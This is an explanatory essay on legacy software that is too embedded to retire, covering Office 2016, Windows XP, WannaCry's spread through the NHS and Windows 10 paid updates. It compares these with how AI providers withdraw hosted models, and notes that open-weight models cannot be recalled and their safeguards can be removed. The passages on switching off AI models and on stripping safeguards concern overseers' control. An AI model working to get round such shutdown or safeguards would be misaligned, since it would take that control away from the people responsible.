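# Legacy software too embedded to retire, from Windows XP to COBOL systems, and what it implies for AI models

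## What retiring software means

On October 14, 2025, Microsoft ended support for Office 2016, an old edition of the package that contains Word, Excel and Outlook. It had told customers there would be "no extension and no extended security updates", but it began issuing security fixes again the next month. Office Watch's *Office 2016 Still Gets Security Updates* (2026) counted 36 of them by July 2026, at least one every month, and Microsoft (2026) published another fifteen in September.

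Microsoft says in its update notes that support for Office 2016 has ended but that it may still issue fixes at its "sole discretion", so customers have no promise of another one. The fixes work with only one of the two ways of installing Office 2016, and Microsoft has not explained why. Office Watch reported that the company keeps the option of issuing fixes for cases where many customers still use an old version and would otherwise be unprotected. In January 2026, Microsoft released an emergency fix for a flaw that attackers were already exploiting, and Office Watch found both Office 2016 and Office 2019, which was also unsupported, on the list of products covered.

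A legacy system is an old system that stays in use because work depends on it, whether or not anyone still maintains it. Hospitals, railways, benefit offices and banks run such systems, often years after the maker or owner first wanted them gone. Retiring one can involve several separate actions, and announcements of a product's "end" often don't distinguish between them.

### Ending sales, ending support, switching off

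A vendor ends sales when it stops offering a product to new customers. It ends support when it stops issuing routine fixes, though the software still runs. A switch-off happens when the vendor or operator makes the software stop working.

Years can pass between these acts, and the last may never happen. Microsoft stopped selling Windows XP, its most popular operating system, in 2010 and ended support on April 8, 2014. Shortly afterwards, XP was still running on 26% of the PCs on the internet, according to figures in Business Insider's *A Hacker Found An Easy Trick To Get Security Fixes*. Those PCs worked as well the day after support ended as the day before, which is largely why their owners felt no hurry.

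Support often ends in stages. WaTech's *End of Support*, a definition from Washington State's technology agency, describes the usual pattern. When "mainstream" support ends, the vendor stops adding features but keeps supplying security fixes until "extended" support ends. Some vendors then offer paid extended support, which provides fixes to customers who stay on the product. An office that buys it can therefore have current fixes while another office running the same software does not.

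Customers do not always know whether their software is still sold or supported. Harband and Roguski (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in Product Lifecycle Management*, complain that notices about the end of sales or support are inconsistent, unreliable and often missing. Both work on standards meant to fix this. One of these, Ecma International's *Common Lifecycle Enumeration (CLE) specification* (2025), gives software makers a common machine-readable vocabulary, with separate entries for the end of marketing, of distribution and of support, and a final "end of life" at which the maker ceases all work. None of the entries means that the software stops running. Even "withdrawn" only cancels an earlier notice. That makes sense for software installed on thousands of customers' machines, which the maker usually cannot shut off.

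### Why unpatched software grows more dangerous

A patch is a change to software already in use that repairs a flaw. Large programs contain many flaws that nobody has found yet, and some would let an outsider read files or take over the machine. The code of an old program stays the same, but attackers learn more about it. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, notes that the risk usually rises once a flaw becomes public, because attackers are then more likely to build tools that exploit it. Only a patch or a corrected version removes the flaw and keeps the program's functions. An organisation without a patch can isolate the machine from the network, buy insurance, accept the risk or uninstall the program.

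A vendor's repairs to its newer products can also make the old one easier to attack. Microsoft's *The Risk of Running Windows XP After Support Ends April 2014* (2013) explains that attackers compare patched code with the earlier code to find the flaw, then look for the same flaw in other versions of the product. While XP had support, Microsoft released fixes for every affected version at the same time, so a patch for one version gave attackers no head start against another. Once support ended, any patch for Windows 7 or 8 could reveal a flaw in XP that would remain unfixed. Between July 2012 and July 2013, Microsoft issued 45 security bulletins that affected XP, and 30 of them also affected Windows 7 and 8. At that rate, patches would give attackers two or more such leads a month. Microsoft had newer versions to sell, but its argument doesn't depend on that, and independent researchers compare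 patches in the same way.

Working out how to exploit a flaw from its patch used to take scarce expertise and a lot of time. Of 25 flaws that the security firm Mandiant analysed in 2020, 16 took a month or more to exploit. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems made by their employer, Anthropic, and found that the strongest could do this work in hours. Companies, meanwhile, have become slower to patch critical flaws. The median time rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 in 2025, according to Verizon's annual survey, cited in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). The number of flaws is also growing, and in July 2026 Microsoft released fixes for more than 600, a record. A supported system may therefore be vulnerable for weeks, and an unsupported one for as long as it stays connected.

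An old machine can put others at risk as well as its owner. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency issued with the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that hackers working for governments break into unsupported routers and firewalls and move from there into modern, supported systems. A vendor that issues a late patch protects the people still using the old software and everyone connected to them, but it also weakens the case for upgrading. Microsoft patched XP in 2017, three years after support ended, and Schneier's *Is Continuing to Patch Windows XP a Mistake?* relayed an argument against doing so.

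### How dependence builds up

In 2013, some customers told Microsoft that they would keep XP until the hardware it ran on failed. Laziness or thrift probably explains some of these decisions, but even a single patch can be hard to install. Souppaya and Scarfone list ordinary reasons for delay: the organisation may have to wait for a scheduled outage, test the patch, update other software that interacts with the patched program, or train employees on a changed interface. Replacing the whole system raises the same difficulties on a much larger scale.

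Suppose a hospital laboratory buys a blood analyser with a built-in Windows XP computer. The manufacturer has certified the analyser only with that version of Windows. A hospital programmer writes a small program that copies results into patients' records and relies on the analyser's exact output format. Technicians learn the screens and a few ways around the faults. After ten years, the laboratory has an archive of results that only the old software opens properly. Nobody decided that the hospital should depend on Windows XP, and each step was sensible at the time. Yet although the laboratory still works, removing XP now means buying or recertifying an analyser, rewriting the link to the records, converting the archive and retraining the staff.

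Moving work from an old system to its replacement is called migration. Economists call the cost of such a move a switching cost, and they say a customer is locked in when that cost ties them to a product. Equipment can be the hardest part to change. Xiao and colleagues point to medical devices and industrial control systems, which are slow or difficult to patch because they often have fixed maintenance windows, built-in software that only the vendor can change, or guarantees of uninterrupted operation. It helps a great deal to have a fallback, which is another system that can take over at once if the first one stops. Many owners of legacy systems have none, since running two systems side by side for years is expensive.

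### Who can stop it from running

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. A developer sets these numbers by training the model on large amounts of text and other data, and a computer then uses them to answer requests. People use these models through chat applications, while other companies' software connects to them through an API, an interface that sends requests to the model and returns its answers.

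A vendor's power to retire software depends first on who can stop it from running. When a program is installed on a customer's own machine, the customer can stop it. The vendor can end sales and support, but the copy keeps working unless the vendor had already built in a way to stop it.

A hosted model runs on computers that the provider or its cloud partner controls, and users reach it over a network, so the provider can switch it off from its own premises. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* defines a "retired" model as one to which requests fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was retired on November 30, 2026, and programs that still sent requests to it through Anthropic's API then received an error message. However, two of the cloud services that offer Claude, one run by Amazon and one by Google, set their own retirement dates, so a model retired on one service may still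 be available on another.

Hosting also gives the provider milder options. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists several, including monitoring use, limiting the rate of requests, updating safeguards and cutting off particular users. A repair to a hosted model also reaches everyone at once, without the weeks of waiting that leave installed software exposed.

None of this applies to an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published so that anyone can keep and run a copy. Nobody can shut down every copy, because each holder controls their own. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released two such models in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that determined attackers could remove the models' safeguards and that the company would be unable to add new protections or revoke access. The *International AI Safety Report*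 (2025) likewise finds no way to recall every copy or ensure that every copy receives safety updates. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the main remaining means of control lie with the websites that distribute models and the companies that deploy them. A website can remove a model, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a motivated person can still get it from someone who saved or reposted it.

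These categories overlap in practice. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a spectrum from models a company keeps for internal use to fully open releases. A customer who rents an open-weight model from a hosting company can lose access much as a user of Claude can. Some users also benefit when a release can't be revoked. A hospital with its own copy of a model, for example, can keep using it after the developer retires it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* counts reduced dependence on a few providers among the benefits of open weights, though it opposes publishing the weights of the most capable systems.

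### Why a provider withdraws a model

Withdrawal means taking an AI model out of use for all or most of its users, whatever the reason, which is usually mundane. Anthropic says it retires old models to make room for better ones because the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in line with the number it serves. It has promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists, so it could later bring a withdrawn model back.

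Time matters more if a provider discovers that a model is dangerous, or if a court or government orders it to stop offering one. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models but sometimes gives less. On October 14, 2026, it announced that it would retire GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. It also reserves the right to move faster where "safety or compliance concerns" require it.

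Customers need the notice because they come to depend on hosted models too. A program written around one model's settings may get an error when it sends the same request to the model's successor. OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests through both models and compare answers, speed and cost before they switch. Customers who have trained their own variant of an OpenAI model lose it when the company shuts down the base model. OpenAI may agree to keep a model running on dedicated machines for some developers after its shutdown date, which is similar to paid extended support.

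The provider of a hosted model can shut it down everywhere the provider controls, which Microsoft could never do with Windows XP. It is harder to say whether the provider would be willing to. Microsoft had no technical need to keep patching Office 2016, but leaving the remaining customers exposed evidently looked worse than going back on its own announcement. If hospitals, banks and government offices came to rely as heavily on one AI model, and the model then turned out to be harmful, its provider would have to weigh the damage from leaving it on against the damage from turning it off. Past retirements, both failed and successful, offer evidence on what decides such a choice, who bears the consequences, and whether a provider might be able to turn a model off but not dare to do it.

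## Windows XP and the WannaCry patch of 2017

Microsoft released Windows XP in August 2001. In September 2007 it announced that support would end on April 8, 2014, which gave customers more than six years to switch. Gartner's *The End of Windows XP Support Is Around the Corner* (2014), an interview with one of the research firm's analysts, estimated that 20 to 25% of computers in large organisations would still run XP on that date. In September 2013, XP ran on 85% of the roughly 800,000 PCs in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), according to research cited in Computer Weekly's *Government signs £5.5m Microsoft deal to extend Windows XP support*.

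Most observers attributed XP's continued use to tight budgets, inertia, its reliability and the poor reception of Windows 8. Its use then declined slowly. XP's share of desktop computers was 17% or 11% in early 2015, depending on which firm measured it, and about 8% by April 2017.

### Paying to stay

Microsoft sold large customers extended support by the year, called custom support. TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft slashed WinXP custom support prices days before axing public patches* reports that the first year cost $200 per device, with ceilings set in late 2012 and early 2013 of as much as $5 million per customer. Days before public patches ended, Microsoft cut the ceiling to $250,000. One company with 10,000 XP machines, which had just refused an offer of $2 million, accepted the new price.

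Daryl Ullman, who advised that company, believed too few customers had signed up and Microsoft was worried about what would happen if attackers found new flaws in XP. Michael Silver, the Gartner analyst, thought Microsoft also wanted to avoid public criticism. Silver said customers really wanted a later end date, but Microsoft would not move it. A lower price was less likely than a later date to anger those who had already spent money on leaving XP.

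The minimum purchase was $150,000 a year, so households and small firms could not get the fixes, even though Microsoft was making them. (For Windows 7 and Windows 10, it later sold yearly paid updates on different terms.)

The British government paid £5.548 million for a year of fixes to XP, Office 2003 and Exchange 2003 across the whole public sector, including the NHS. To get them, an organisation needed a "robust plan" to move off the old software within the year. A year later, government purchasing officials negotiated another deal, but departments' technology chiefs rejected it. The official account, Government Technology blog's *Update on the Customer Support Agreement for Windows XP* (2015), describes a "collective decision" after seven years' warning. Computer Weekly's *Whitehall technology chiefs vetoed new Windows XP support deal* reported that the chiefs wanted to force organisations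 that were slow to leave XP to move. The magazine used XP's share of the proposed price to estimate that up to a third of the government's XP machines were still in use. Departments could still buy support on their own, at a price that rose each year.

Reports of the price of Microsoft's custom support differ slightly. The Register's *While Microsoft griped about NSA exploit stockpiles, it stockpiled patches* (2017) gives the NHS rates as $200 per desktop in the first year, $400 in the second and $800 in the third. The Financial Times, as quoted in Millennium Post's *Microsoft's free custom support could have stopped 'WannaCrypt'*, said the general price reached $1,000.

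Very large customers paid less per machine. In June 2015 the US Navy agreed to pay $9.1 million for about another year of support for 100,000 workstations, or $91 each. That was less than the cost of a new operating system, according to Defense One's *Navy forks over $9.1 million for XP support* (2015). An optional extra year would have brought the total to $30.8 million. The Navy was late for unusual reasons. Bekker explained in *Hard Data on Windows XP Support Costs from the Navy* (2015) that ships at sea can't take their networks down for long periods of maintenance, and that delays to a separate network contract had held up the work on land.

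Another Gartner analyst, Neil MacDonald, argued in *Best Practices for Secure Use of Windows XP* (2014), published on the day support ended, that most organisations could keep the risk of running XP tolerable without paying Microsoft.

### The flaw and the worm

Windows includes a service that lets computers on a network share files. An old version of this service miscalculated the size of some incoming data. An attacker could send it a specially made message that caused it to overwrite part of the computer's memory and run the attacker's code. The computer's user didn't have to open an attachment or click on anything.

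The US National Security Agency (NSA) had built a hacking tool around the flaw, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole the tool. Schneier on Security's *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities* says the NSA alerted Microsoft after discovering the theft. On March 14, 2017, Microsoft released a patch for every version of Windows it still supported, from Vista to Windows 10. It released nothing to the general public for XP, Server 2003 or the original Windows 8. The Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later.

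On Friday, May 12, somebody used it to launch WannaCry, a ransomware program that encrypted victims' files and demanded $300 in bitcoin for the key. WannaCry was also a worm, meaning that it copied itself from one computer to the next without human help. Each infected machine searched the local network and the internet for others with the flaw. The attack hit the Spanish telephone company Telefónica, the carmaker Renault, Germany's railways and FedEx. By the usual estimate, it reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries.

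Before doing any damage, WannaCry tried to contact a particular web address, and it stopped if the address responded. That evening Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security firm Kryptos Logic, registered the address, and machines infected after that generally kept their files. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) estimates that the worm had disrupted a few hundred thousand systems by then, and that the "kill switch" neutralised another 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections in the next two weeks, a figure that counts many machines more than once.

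Late on May 12, Microsoft released a free patch for XP, Windows 8 and Server 2003. Its *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017) called this a "highly unusual step" and said the company was acting to protect its "customer ecosystem overall".

### Microsoft already had the patch

Microsoft had finished the XP patch about three months before it released it to the public that Friday. The Register examined the released files and found that Microsoft had built and digitally signed them on February 11 and 13, in the same week as the patches for supported versions.

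Paying customers almost certainly had the XP patch before Microsoft released it to the public. In its announcement, Microsoft described XP as being "in custom support only" and said that it was making the update for such platforms "broadly available", which implies that availability had previously been limited. BusinessLIVE (2017), in a Reuters story, reported that Microsoft had previously offered the patch only to paying customers. The Register inferred that they had received it months earlier, but it had no delivery date, and when it asked about the timing, Microsoft only referred it to an earlier blog post. Microsoft was more open about another batch of fixes a month later, writing in *June 2017 security update release* (2017) that some were for older platforms under custom support agreements and that it was now making them public.

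The Financial Times accused Microsoft of holding back a free update that could have slowed the attack. Microsoft replied that custom support is a "stopgap measure" and that it would rather customers upgraded, according to The Jakarta Post's *Microsoft withheld update that could have slowed WannaCry* (2017). Microsoft did hold the update back, but releasing it earlier probably would not have slowed the attack, because WannaCry was very bad at infecting XP.

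### The damage in England's hospitals

The UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) is the fullest account of what WannaCry did to one large organisation, the NHS in England, where bodies called trusts run the hospitals. The worm affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts. It locked staff out of computers or equipment at 34 of them, and disrupted the other 46 without infecting them. Some of those 46 had shut down email and other systems as a precaution because they had no timely central instructions, while others depended on records held by an infected neighbour. The worm also infected 595 family doctors' practices.

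Staff went back to pen and paper and used WhatsApp on their own phones to share information because email was down in many places. Five trusts had to divert emergency patients to other hospitals. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments, including operations, but the count excluded repeat outpatient visits. It used the normal ratio of repeat to first visits to estimate a total of 19,494. At least 139 patients had an urgent appointment for suspected cancer cancelled.

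Trusts reported no cases of harm to patients, but this is only weak reassurance. The auditors relied on trusts to report harm through existing channels, and nobody recorded how many ambulances were diverted or how many family doctors' appointments were lost. The NHS also did not calculate what the attack cost it. It paid no ransom, but it did pay for overtime, outside consultants and data restoration, and patients bore much of the remaining burden.

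The NHS had been warned repeatedly. In 2014, the health department and the Cabinet Office told trusts to have plans for leaving XP by April 2015. NHS Digital, the service's technology agency, sent alerts on March 17 and April 28, 2017, asking trusts to install Microsoft's new patch. But the health department had no formal way to check whether trusts had complied. NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and all of them had failed, but it had no power to make them fix the problems.

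About 5% of the NHS's computers and medical equipment still ran XP on the day of the attack. This included machines such as MRI scanners, which manufacturers generally maintain and trusts can't update themselves. According to NHS England and NHS Digital, the manufacturers' support was often poor. A trust could protect such a scanner by disconnecting it from the network, but might then have to move the images by hand.

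### Did XP spread the worm?

In the first days, almost everyone assumed that old versions of Windows were to blame. On the day of the attack, the news site Krebs on Security wrote that many of the hardest-hit organisations were still running unsupported versions. It also repeated British press reports that about 90% of NHS care facilities used XP. That figure and the official 5% could both be true, because a hospital with one XP scanner counts as a facility that uses XP.

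Data that came in over the next two weeks contradicted the story. The antivirus maker Kaspersky found that 98.4% of the WannaCry attacks it detected were on machines running Windows 7. Its research director, Costin Raiu, told Computerworld that there had been fewer than a dozen cases on XP, most of which looked like researchers infecting their own machines. BitSight, a firm that rates companies' security, examined 160,000 affected computers for Reuters and attributed 67% of infections to Windows 7 and 15% to Windows 10. XP and several other versions accounted for the rest.

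Both sets of figures are imperfect. Kaspersky counted only attacks that its own product had blocked on its customers' machines. BitSight's 15% for Windows 10 is odd, because Microsoft found that the worm's method of attack didn't work on that version. Some users may have run the program by accident, or BitSight may have misidentified some machines. Still, Windows 7 ran on roughly half of the world's PCs but made up a far larger share of the machines in both firms' figures. In England, too, NHS Digital told the auditors that most of the infected devices ran Windows 7.

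Kryptos Logic tested WannaCry in a laboratory by running it on one computer and letting it attack others that lacked the patch. It infected the Windows 7 machine after several attempts. Neither of two XP machines with different sets of updates became infected, though one crashed to the blue error screen. To make infection easier, the researchers then installed the backdoor that WannaCry normally creates itself. WannaCry soon began encrypting files on the Windows 7 machine and using it to attack other computers, while both XP machines kept crashing and restarting. WannaCry could encrypt an XP machine's files only when someone ran the program on it directly.

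The Register admitted in *Windows XP crashed too much to spread WannaCrypt* (2017) that it had shared the early assumption. XP machines still had the flaw, however, and a crash can also stop a hospital's work. Kryptos Logic thought WannaCry had probably caused many crashes that nobody traced to it, which counts of infections would not include.

Most of WannaCry's known damage came through a supported product for which a free patch had been available for eight weeks. The case is therefore weaker evidence of the danger of unsupported software than its reputation suggests, and better evidence of how slowly organisations patch any software. Verizon's survey of security breaches that year, which BusinessLIVE cited, found that it took three months for even half of organisations to install a major new patch. The NHS could also have kept the worm out by managing its firewalls properly, whatever version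 of Windows it ran.

It also changes the likely reason for the XP patch. Microsoft may have believed on May 12, as most people did, that XP machines were spreading the worm. Raiu thought the company more likely feared a successor that used a version of the stolen tool adapted to work reliably on XP.

### Two more exceptions

Microsoft patched XP again on June 13, 2017, along with Vista, Windows 8 and Server 2003, this time without an outbreak. The company cited a "heightened risk" of attack because of "past nation-state activity and disclosures". Computerworld's *There's a reason Microsoft is patching Windows XP again this month* (2017) connected the fixes to the Shadow Brokers' leak.

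Microsoft did not want the release to be taken as a precedent. Eric Doerr, who spoke for its security team, said it "should not be viewed as a departure from our standard servicing policies" (Redmond Channel Partner, 2017). In its instructions for customers, Microsoft also denied "a change in policy" and encouraged them to upgrade (Microsoft, 2017). The patches would have been most useful to people who were already paying attention, because customers on the old versions had to find and download the fixes themselves.

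Microsoft made another exception on May 14, 2019, five years after it ended support for XP, to patch a flaw in the feature for operating a Windows computer remotely. The flaw affected XP, Server 2003 and some versions that were still supported, including Windows 7. As with the file-sharing flaw, a worm could exploit it because an attacker needed neither a password nor any action by the user. Microsoft had seen no attacks, but Simon Pope, its director of incident response, considered it "highly likely" that criminals would develop one, Krebs on Security reported. The public received this XP patch before any worm existed, whereas the 2017 patch had reached the public after the worm was already spreading.

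Each time, Microsoft gave a reason for making an exception. But a customer who had ignored the 2014 deadline could see that Microsoft had repeatedly released free XP fixes when the danger seemed greatest, and could plan on it doing so again.

### Do rescue patches reward delay?

Giving a free patch to users of unsupported software creates what economists call moral hazard: people take more risk when they expect someone else to cover the loss. Suppose two hospitals face the same deadline to replace XP. One spends its equipment budget on replacing it, while the other buys beds and still gets the patch when a worm appears. The first hospital has paid for protection that the second received free, and both will take the next deadline less seriously. Customers who bought custom support have a similar grievance.

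Britain's technology chiefs acted on this reasoning when they refused to renew the XP contract. XP went from 85% of NHS PCs in 2013 to about 35% of users in 2015 and about 5% of all equipment in 2017. This decline fits the view that refusing support speeds migration, but doesn't prove it. The figures measure slightly different things, the sharpest fall seems to have begun while the contract was still running, and ordinary replacement of old computers must also have contributed.

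They also show the limits of that pressure. The 5% that remained included scanners that trusts couldn't update and programs that would not run on anything newer. A hospital in that position can't migrate faster to avoid missing a patch unless it can afford a new scanner, so it remains exposed.

Lin (2017), in *Microsoft's Response to WannaCrypt*, took the stricter side. He compared patching to washing one's hands before meals and argued that an administrator who doesn't do it needs a very good reason. After learning that WannaCry had hit Windows 7 harder than XP, he added a correction but kept the argument, since users of both had failed to keep their systems current.

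The same comparison with disease supports the other side. Morris (2017), in *Microsoft Windows Now Patched Against WannaCry Ransomware Attack*, pointed out that unprotected machines threaten other users, as carriers of a virus do. Microsoft could reasonably leave XP owners to live with their choice if an attack harmed only them, but a worm also harms people who had no say in it, such as patients at a neighbouring hospital. XP happened to spread WannaCry poorly, but nobody could count on that with the next worm.

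This second argument is stronger for the flaws that Microsoft patched in May 2017 and May 2019, both of which a worm could use. It would not justify free fixes for every flaw in XP, and Microsoft didn't offer them. Someone who stayed on XP hoping for rescue still went without most security fixes for years. A vendor that steps in only when a flaw threatens other people keeps most of the pressure on customers to upgrade, but looks inconsistent. The extra cost is small when the patch already exists, but custom support becomes harder to sell if customers expect the most important fixes for free.

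Roberts (2017) observed in *Microsoft’s Old Software Is Dangerous. Is There a Duty to Fix It?* that a company that makes its money from upgrades, like Microsoft, may gain by leaving old flaws alone. Carmakers are liable for faulty ignition switches, but software licences protect Microsoft from most claims over defects. Jennifer Granick, a specialist in computer law at Stanford, told Roberts that it would be unreasonable to hold Microsoft liable for everything someone could do with the 50 million lines of code in Windows 10.

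Jeremiah Grossman, of the security company SentinelOne, thought Microsoft had done all that anyone could reasonably expect, but that governments might have to go further. They could compel a vendor that ends support for important software to publish its source code so that others could repair it. Roberts suggested that Microsoft could also pay people to find and fix the flaws. Publishing the code would also help attackers search for flaws, and it wouldn't help NHS trusts that can't install patches on equipment such as MRI scanners, whoever writes the patches.

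## Paid updates for Windows 7 and Windows 10

Microsoft had sold custom support for XP to large customers at prices it negotiated and sometimes cut. For Windows 7, whose support ended on January 14, 2020, it replaced these deals with a standard product called Extended Security Updates (ESU). It used the same model when support for Windows 10 ended on October 14, 2025.

### How the programme works

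A business buys updates by the year for each PC it wants to keep on the old system. XP custom support had a large minimum purchase, but under this programme Microsoft will sell a single licence. The customer gets fixes for security flaws that Microsoft rates "critical" or "important", but no other fixes, new features or general technical support. The PC must run 22H2, the last version of Windows 10.

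The Windows 10 price started at $61 per PC for the first year and doubles annually, to $122 and then $244. Business coverage ends for good on October 10, 2028. A company that joins in the second year must also pay for the first, so it can't save money by going without fixes until a dangerous flaw appears and then buying only the year that covers it. Windows Forum's *Windows 10 ESU Year 2* (2026) puts the bill for these late joiners at $183 per PC, three times the first-year price.

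*When to use Windows 10 Extended Security Updates* (Leznek, 2024), Microsoft's announcement of the prices, called the programme a "temporary bridge". It also offered a first-year price of $45 for PCs that a company manages through Microsoft's cloud services, Intune or Windows Autopatch. Updates are free for copies of Windows 10 that run in Microsoft's cloud. A customer can therefore pay less to stay on Windows 10 by buying another Microsoft service.

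Windows 7 had the same three-year limit and annual doubling, and its paid updates ended in January 2023. ITPro's *New Windows 10 prices show Microsoft is getting desperate in pushing users* gives its prices as $25, $50 and $100 for the three years, while ZDNET's *Want to keep getting Windows 10 updates next year?* gives $50 for the first year and $350 in total. Microsoft charged less to customers with enterprise subscriptions, which probably explains the difference. The Windows 10 price is more than double ITPro's figure but 22% above ZDNET's.

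In September 2026, Microsoft also began selling ESU for Windows 10 Enterprise LTSC 2021, an edition for specialised equipment whose software should rarely change. Ordinary support for that edition ends on January 12, 2027, according to Microsoft's *Plan for Windows 10 Enterprise LTSC 2021 end of support*.

### Households and the European terms

Microsoft did not sell Windows 7 updates to households. Its first consumer offer came with Windows 10, as GB News' *Threatening Windows 10 users with new fees isn't working* noted, and cost $30 for one year. In June 2025 Microsoft began letting users avoid the fee by syncing their PC settings to its cloud or redeeming 1,000 points from its loyalty scheme, Microsoft Rewards.

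According to Microsoft's *Windows 10 Consumer Extended Security Updates (ESU)*, one consumer licence covers up to ten PCs. A household with ten PCs would pay at most $30, while an office with ten would pay $610 for the first year. Microsoft bars commercial use of the consumer programme and doesn't offer it on PCs that belong to a company's managed network.

European consumer groups pressed Microsoft to protect PCs that could not move to Windows 11. Microsoft responded by dropping the fee and the other two conditions in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Particle.news' *Microsoft Offers Free Windows 10 ESU to EEA Consumers Through October 2026* reported. Users there only have to sign in with a Microsoft account. In France, critics held a mock funeral for Windows 10 and accused the company of planned obsolescence, or deliberately shortening the life of usable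 products, Windows Central's *Critics on Microsoft extending Windows 10 support for free through 2027* reported.

On June 25, 2026, Microsoft gave consumers everywhere a second year of Windows 10 security updates, until October 12, 2027. PCs already in the programme got the extra year automatically, so people who had paid $30 for one year received two. Licensing School's *Windows 10 ESUs for consumers* confirms that the terms for businesses did not change.

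Microsoft made the change by adding an editor's note to a blog post and editing its support page, without issuing a press release. Bissett (2026), in *Microsoft Moved the Windows 10 Deadline in a Footnote*, admitted that a website that tracks such dates had left the old deadline on four of its pages for 76 days. Gelling (2026), in *Triumph for Windows 10 users as Microsoft extends free support*, welcomed the extension on behalf of New Zealand's consumer organisation. A more prominent announcement might have encouraged households to put off upgrading, but it would also have reached people who didn't know they could enrol.

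### Why many PCs could not move

The upgrade to Windows 11 is free for PCs that meet its hardware requirements. The processor must be on an approved list, which excludes most chips made before about 2018. The PC also needs a TPM, a component that stores encryption keys separately from the rest of the machine, and Secure Boot, which checks that nobody has tampered with the software that starts Windows. These features make some attacks harder. But the owner of an older laptop usually can't replace its processor, so has to buy a new computer to upgrade, even if the old one works well.

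In 2025 the software company ControlUp found that 13% of business PCs and one in four consumer PCs failed at least one of these requirements, according to Particle.news' *Microsoft Extends Free Windows 10 Security Updates to October 2026*. Hardware was a larger obstacle for households than for businesses, and households had less money and expertise to overcome it.

A year later, hardware was the reason for few of the business PCs still on Windows 10. *Windows 10 Holdouts Carry Three Times the Risk of Windows 11* (Libeer, 2026) analysed data from customers of Lansweeper, which sells software for tracking companies' devices. Only 2.8% of the PCs still on Windows 10 had hardware unsuitable for Windows 11. These made up about one in 200 of all the Windows PCs in the data. Companies may have replaced most of their unsuitable PCs by then, though ControlUp and Lansweeper may also have counted differently.

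Hospitals and drug companies had the highest share of PCs on Windows 10, at 23%, but only 1.1% of those PCs had unsuitable hardware. Lansweeper's Esben Dochy explained in Computer Weekly's *A fifth of PC devices still on Windows 10* that a new operating system can force a hospital to have a medical device recertified. The Dutch trade article *Een jaar na einde support Windows 10* (2026) similarly says that when a PC is attached to a till, production line or laboratory instrument, the equipment's supplier decides when the PC can move, and may charge heavily for a version certified for Windows 11 or not have one. NHS trusts had the same trouble with their XP scanners.

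Small firms were also slower than large ones, with 21.4% of their PCs on Windows 10 compared with 16.6% at large firms. Dochy said small firms lack bulk discounts and dedicated IT staff, and face less pressure from regulators and insurers. TechRadar's *Windows 11 still can't topple its older sibling* pointed out that even where the hardware is suitable, a company has to test its programs and retrain employees.

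### The cost of keeping 1,000 office PCs

Suppose a company has 1,000 PCs on Windows 10 when support ends. The table shows what it would pay at list price if it kept them all for three years, and what it would pay if it kept 1,000 in the first year, 400 in the second and 100 in the third.

| Year of paid updates | Price per PC | All 1,000 PCs stay | 1,000, then 400, then 100 stay |
|---|---|---|---|
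| First | $61 | $61,000 | $61,000 |
| Second | $122 | $122,000 | $48,800 |
| Third | $244 | $244,000 | $24,400 |
| Total | $427 | $427,000 | $134,200 |

If the company managed its PCs through Microsoft's cloud services and the $45 price doubled in the same way, keeping all of them would cost $315,000. In the gradual case, the annual bill falls because the company moves its PCs faster than the price per PC rises.

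Paying for updates makes more financial sense for a company that would otherwise have to buy new PCs. If a new PC costs $800 and lasts five years, each year of delay saves about $160. The fee is below that in the first two years and well above it in the third, so such a company has a financial reason to pay for two years and then replace its PCs. A company whose PCs can already run Windows 11 saves nothing on hardware, and the fee only buys it time for testing and training. Waiting has also become riskier for companies that need new PCs. *Een jaar na einde support Windows 10* reports that average PC prices are rising by more than 18% in 2026 because of a memory shortage.

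### Whether rising prices speed migration

Windows 10 still ran on more than 40% of devices on the day support ended, according to SecurityWeek's *Windows 10 Still on Over 40% of Devices* (2025). The analytics firm Statcounter measured it at 27.8% of worldwide web traffic from Windows desktops in September 2026. Among business PCs counted by Lansweeper, its share fell further, from about 50% in mid-2025 to 16.9% a year later. Microsoft says Windows runs on 1.6 billion active PCs but doesn't break that total down by version, according to Windows Latest (2026).

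The timing only weakly supports the idea that the doubling of the price caused the fall. Statcounter recorded most of the fall in the first two months of 2026, when Windows 10's share fell from 44.68% to 26.45%, long before the second-year price took effect in October. TechRadar's *Has the death of Windows 10 finally begun?* suggested that rising PC prices were a likelier cause. The steepness of the drop may be partly due to Statcounter counting web visits rather than machines, but Libeer also found a large decline over the first half of the year. Some companies may have moved early to avoid the higher fee, which Microsoft had announced in 2024. But the announcement didn't reduce use at first, and GB News reported that the number of people using Windows 10 was rising even after Microsoft had published the fees.

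Businesses appear to have left Windows 10 faster than households, which don't face the doubling in price. In Germany, the security company ESET estimated that 48.5% of home PCs still ran Windows 10 during the period of free updates, according to Particle.news' *Nearly Half of German Home PCs Still Run Windows 10*. *Een jaar na einde support Windows 10* attributes some of the delay in Europe to the free updates, which gave consumers little reason to move.

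The comparison fits the theory that price matters, but businesses also differ from households in other ways. More of their PCs could run Windows 11, and many had IT departments to do the work. Businesses also had reasons to leave unrelated to Microsoft's fee. Payment-card rules require supported software, and insurers now ask about unsupported systems and may refuse claims involving them, Libeer reported. About two-thirds of large companies had finished moving by the deadline, according to the research firm Omdia, so they left before the first paid updates arrived.

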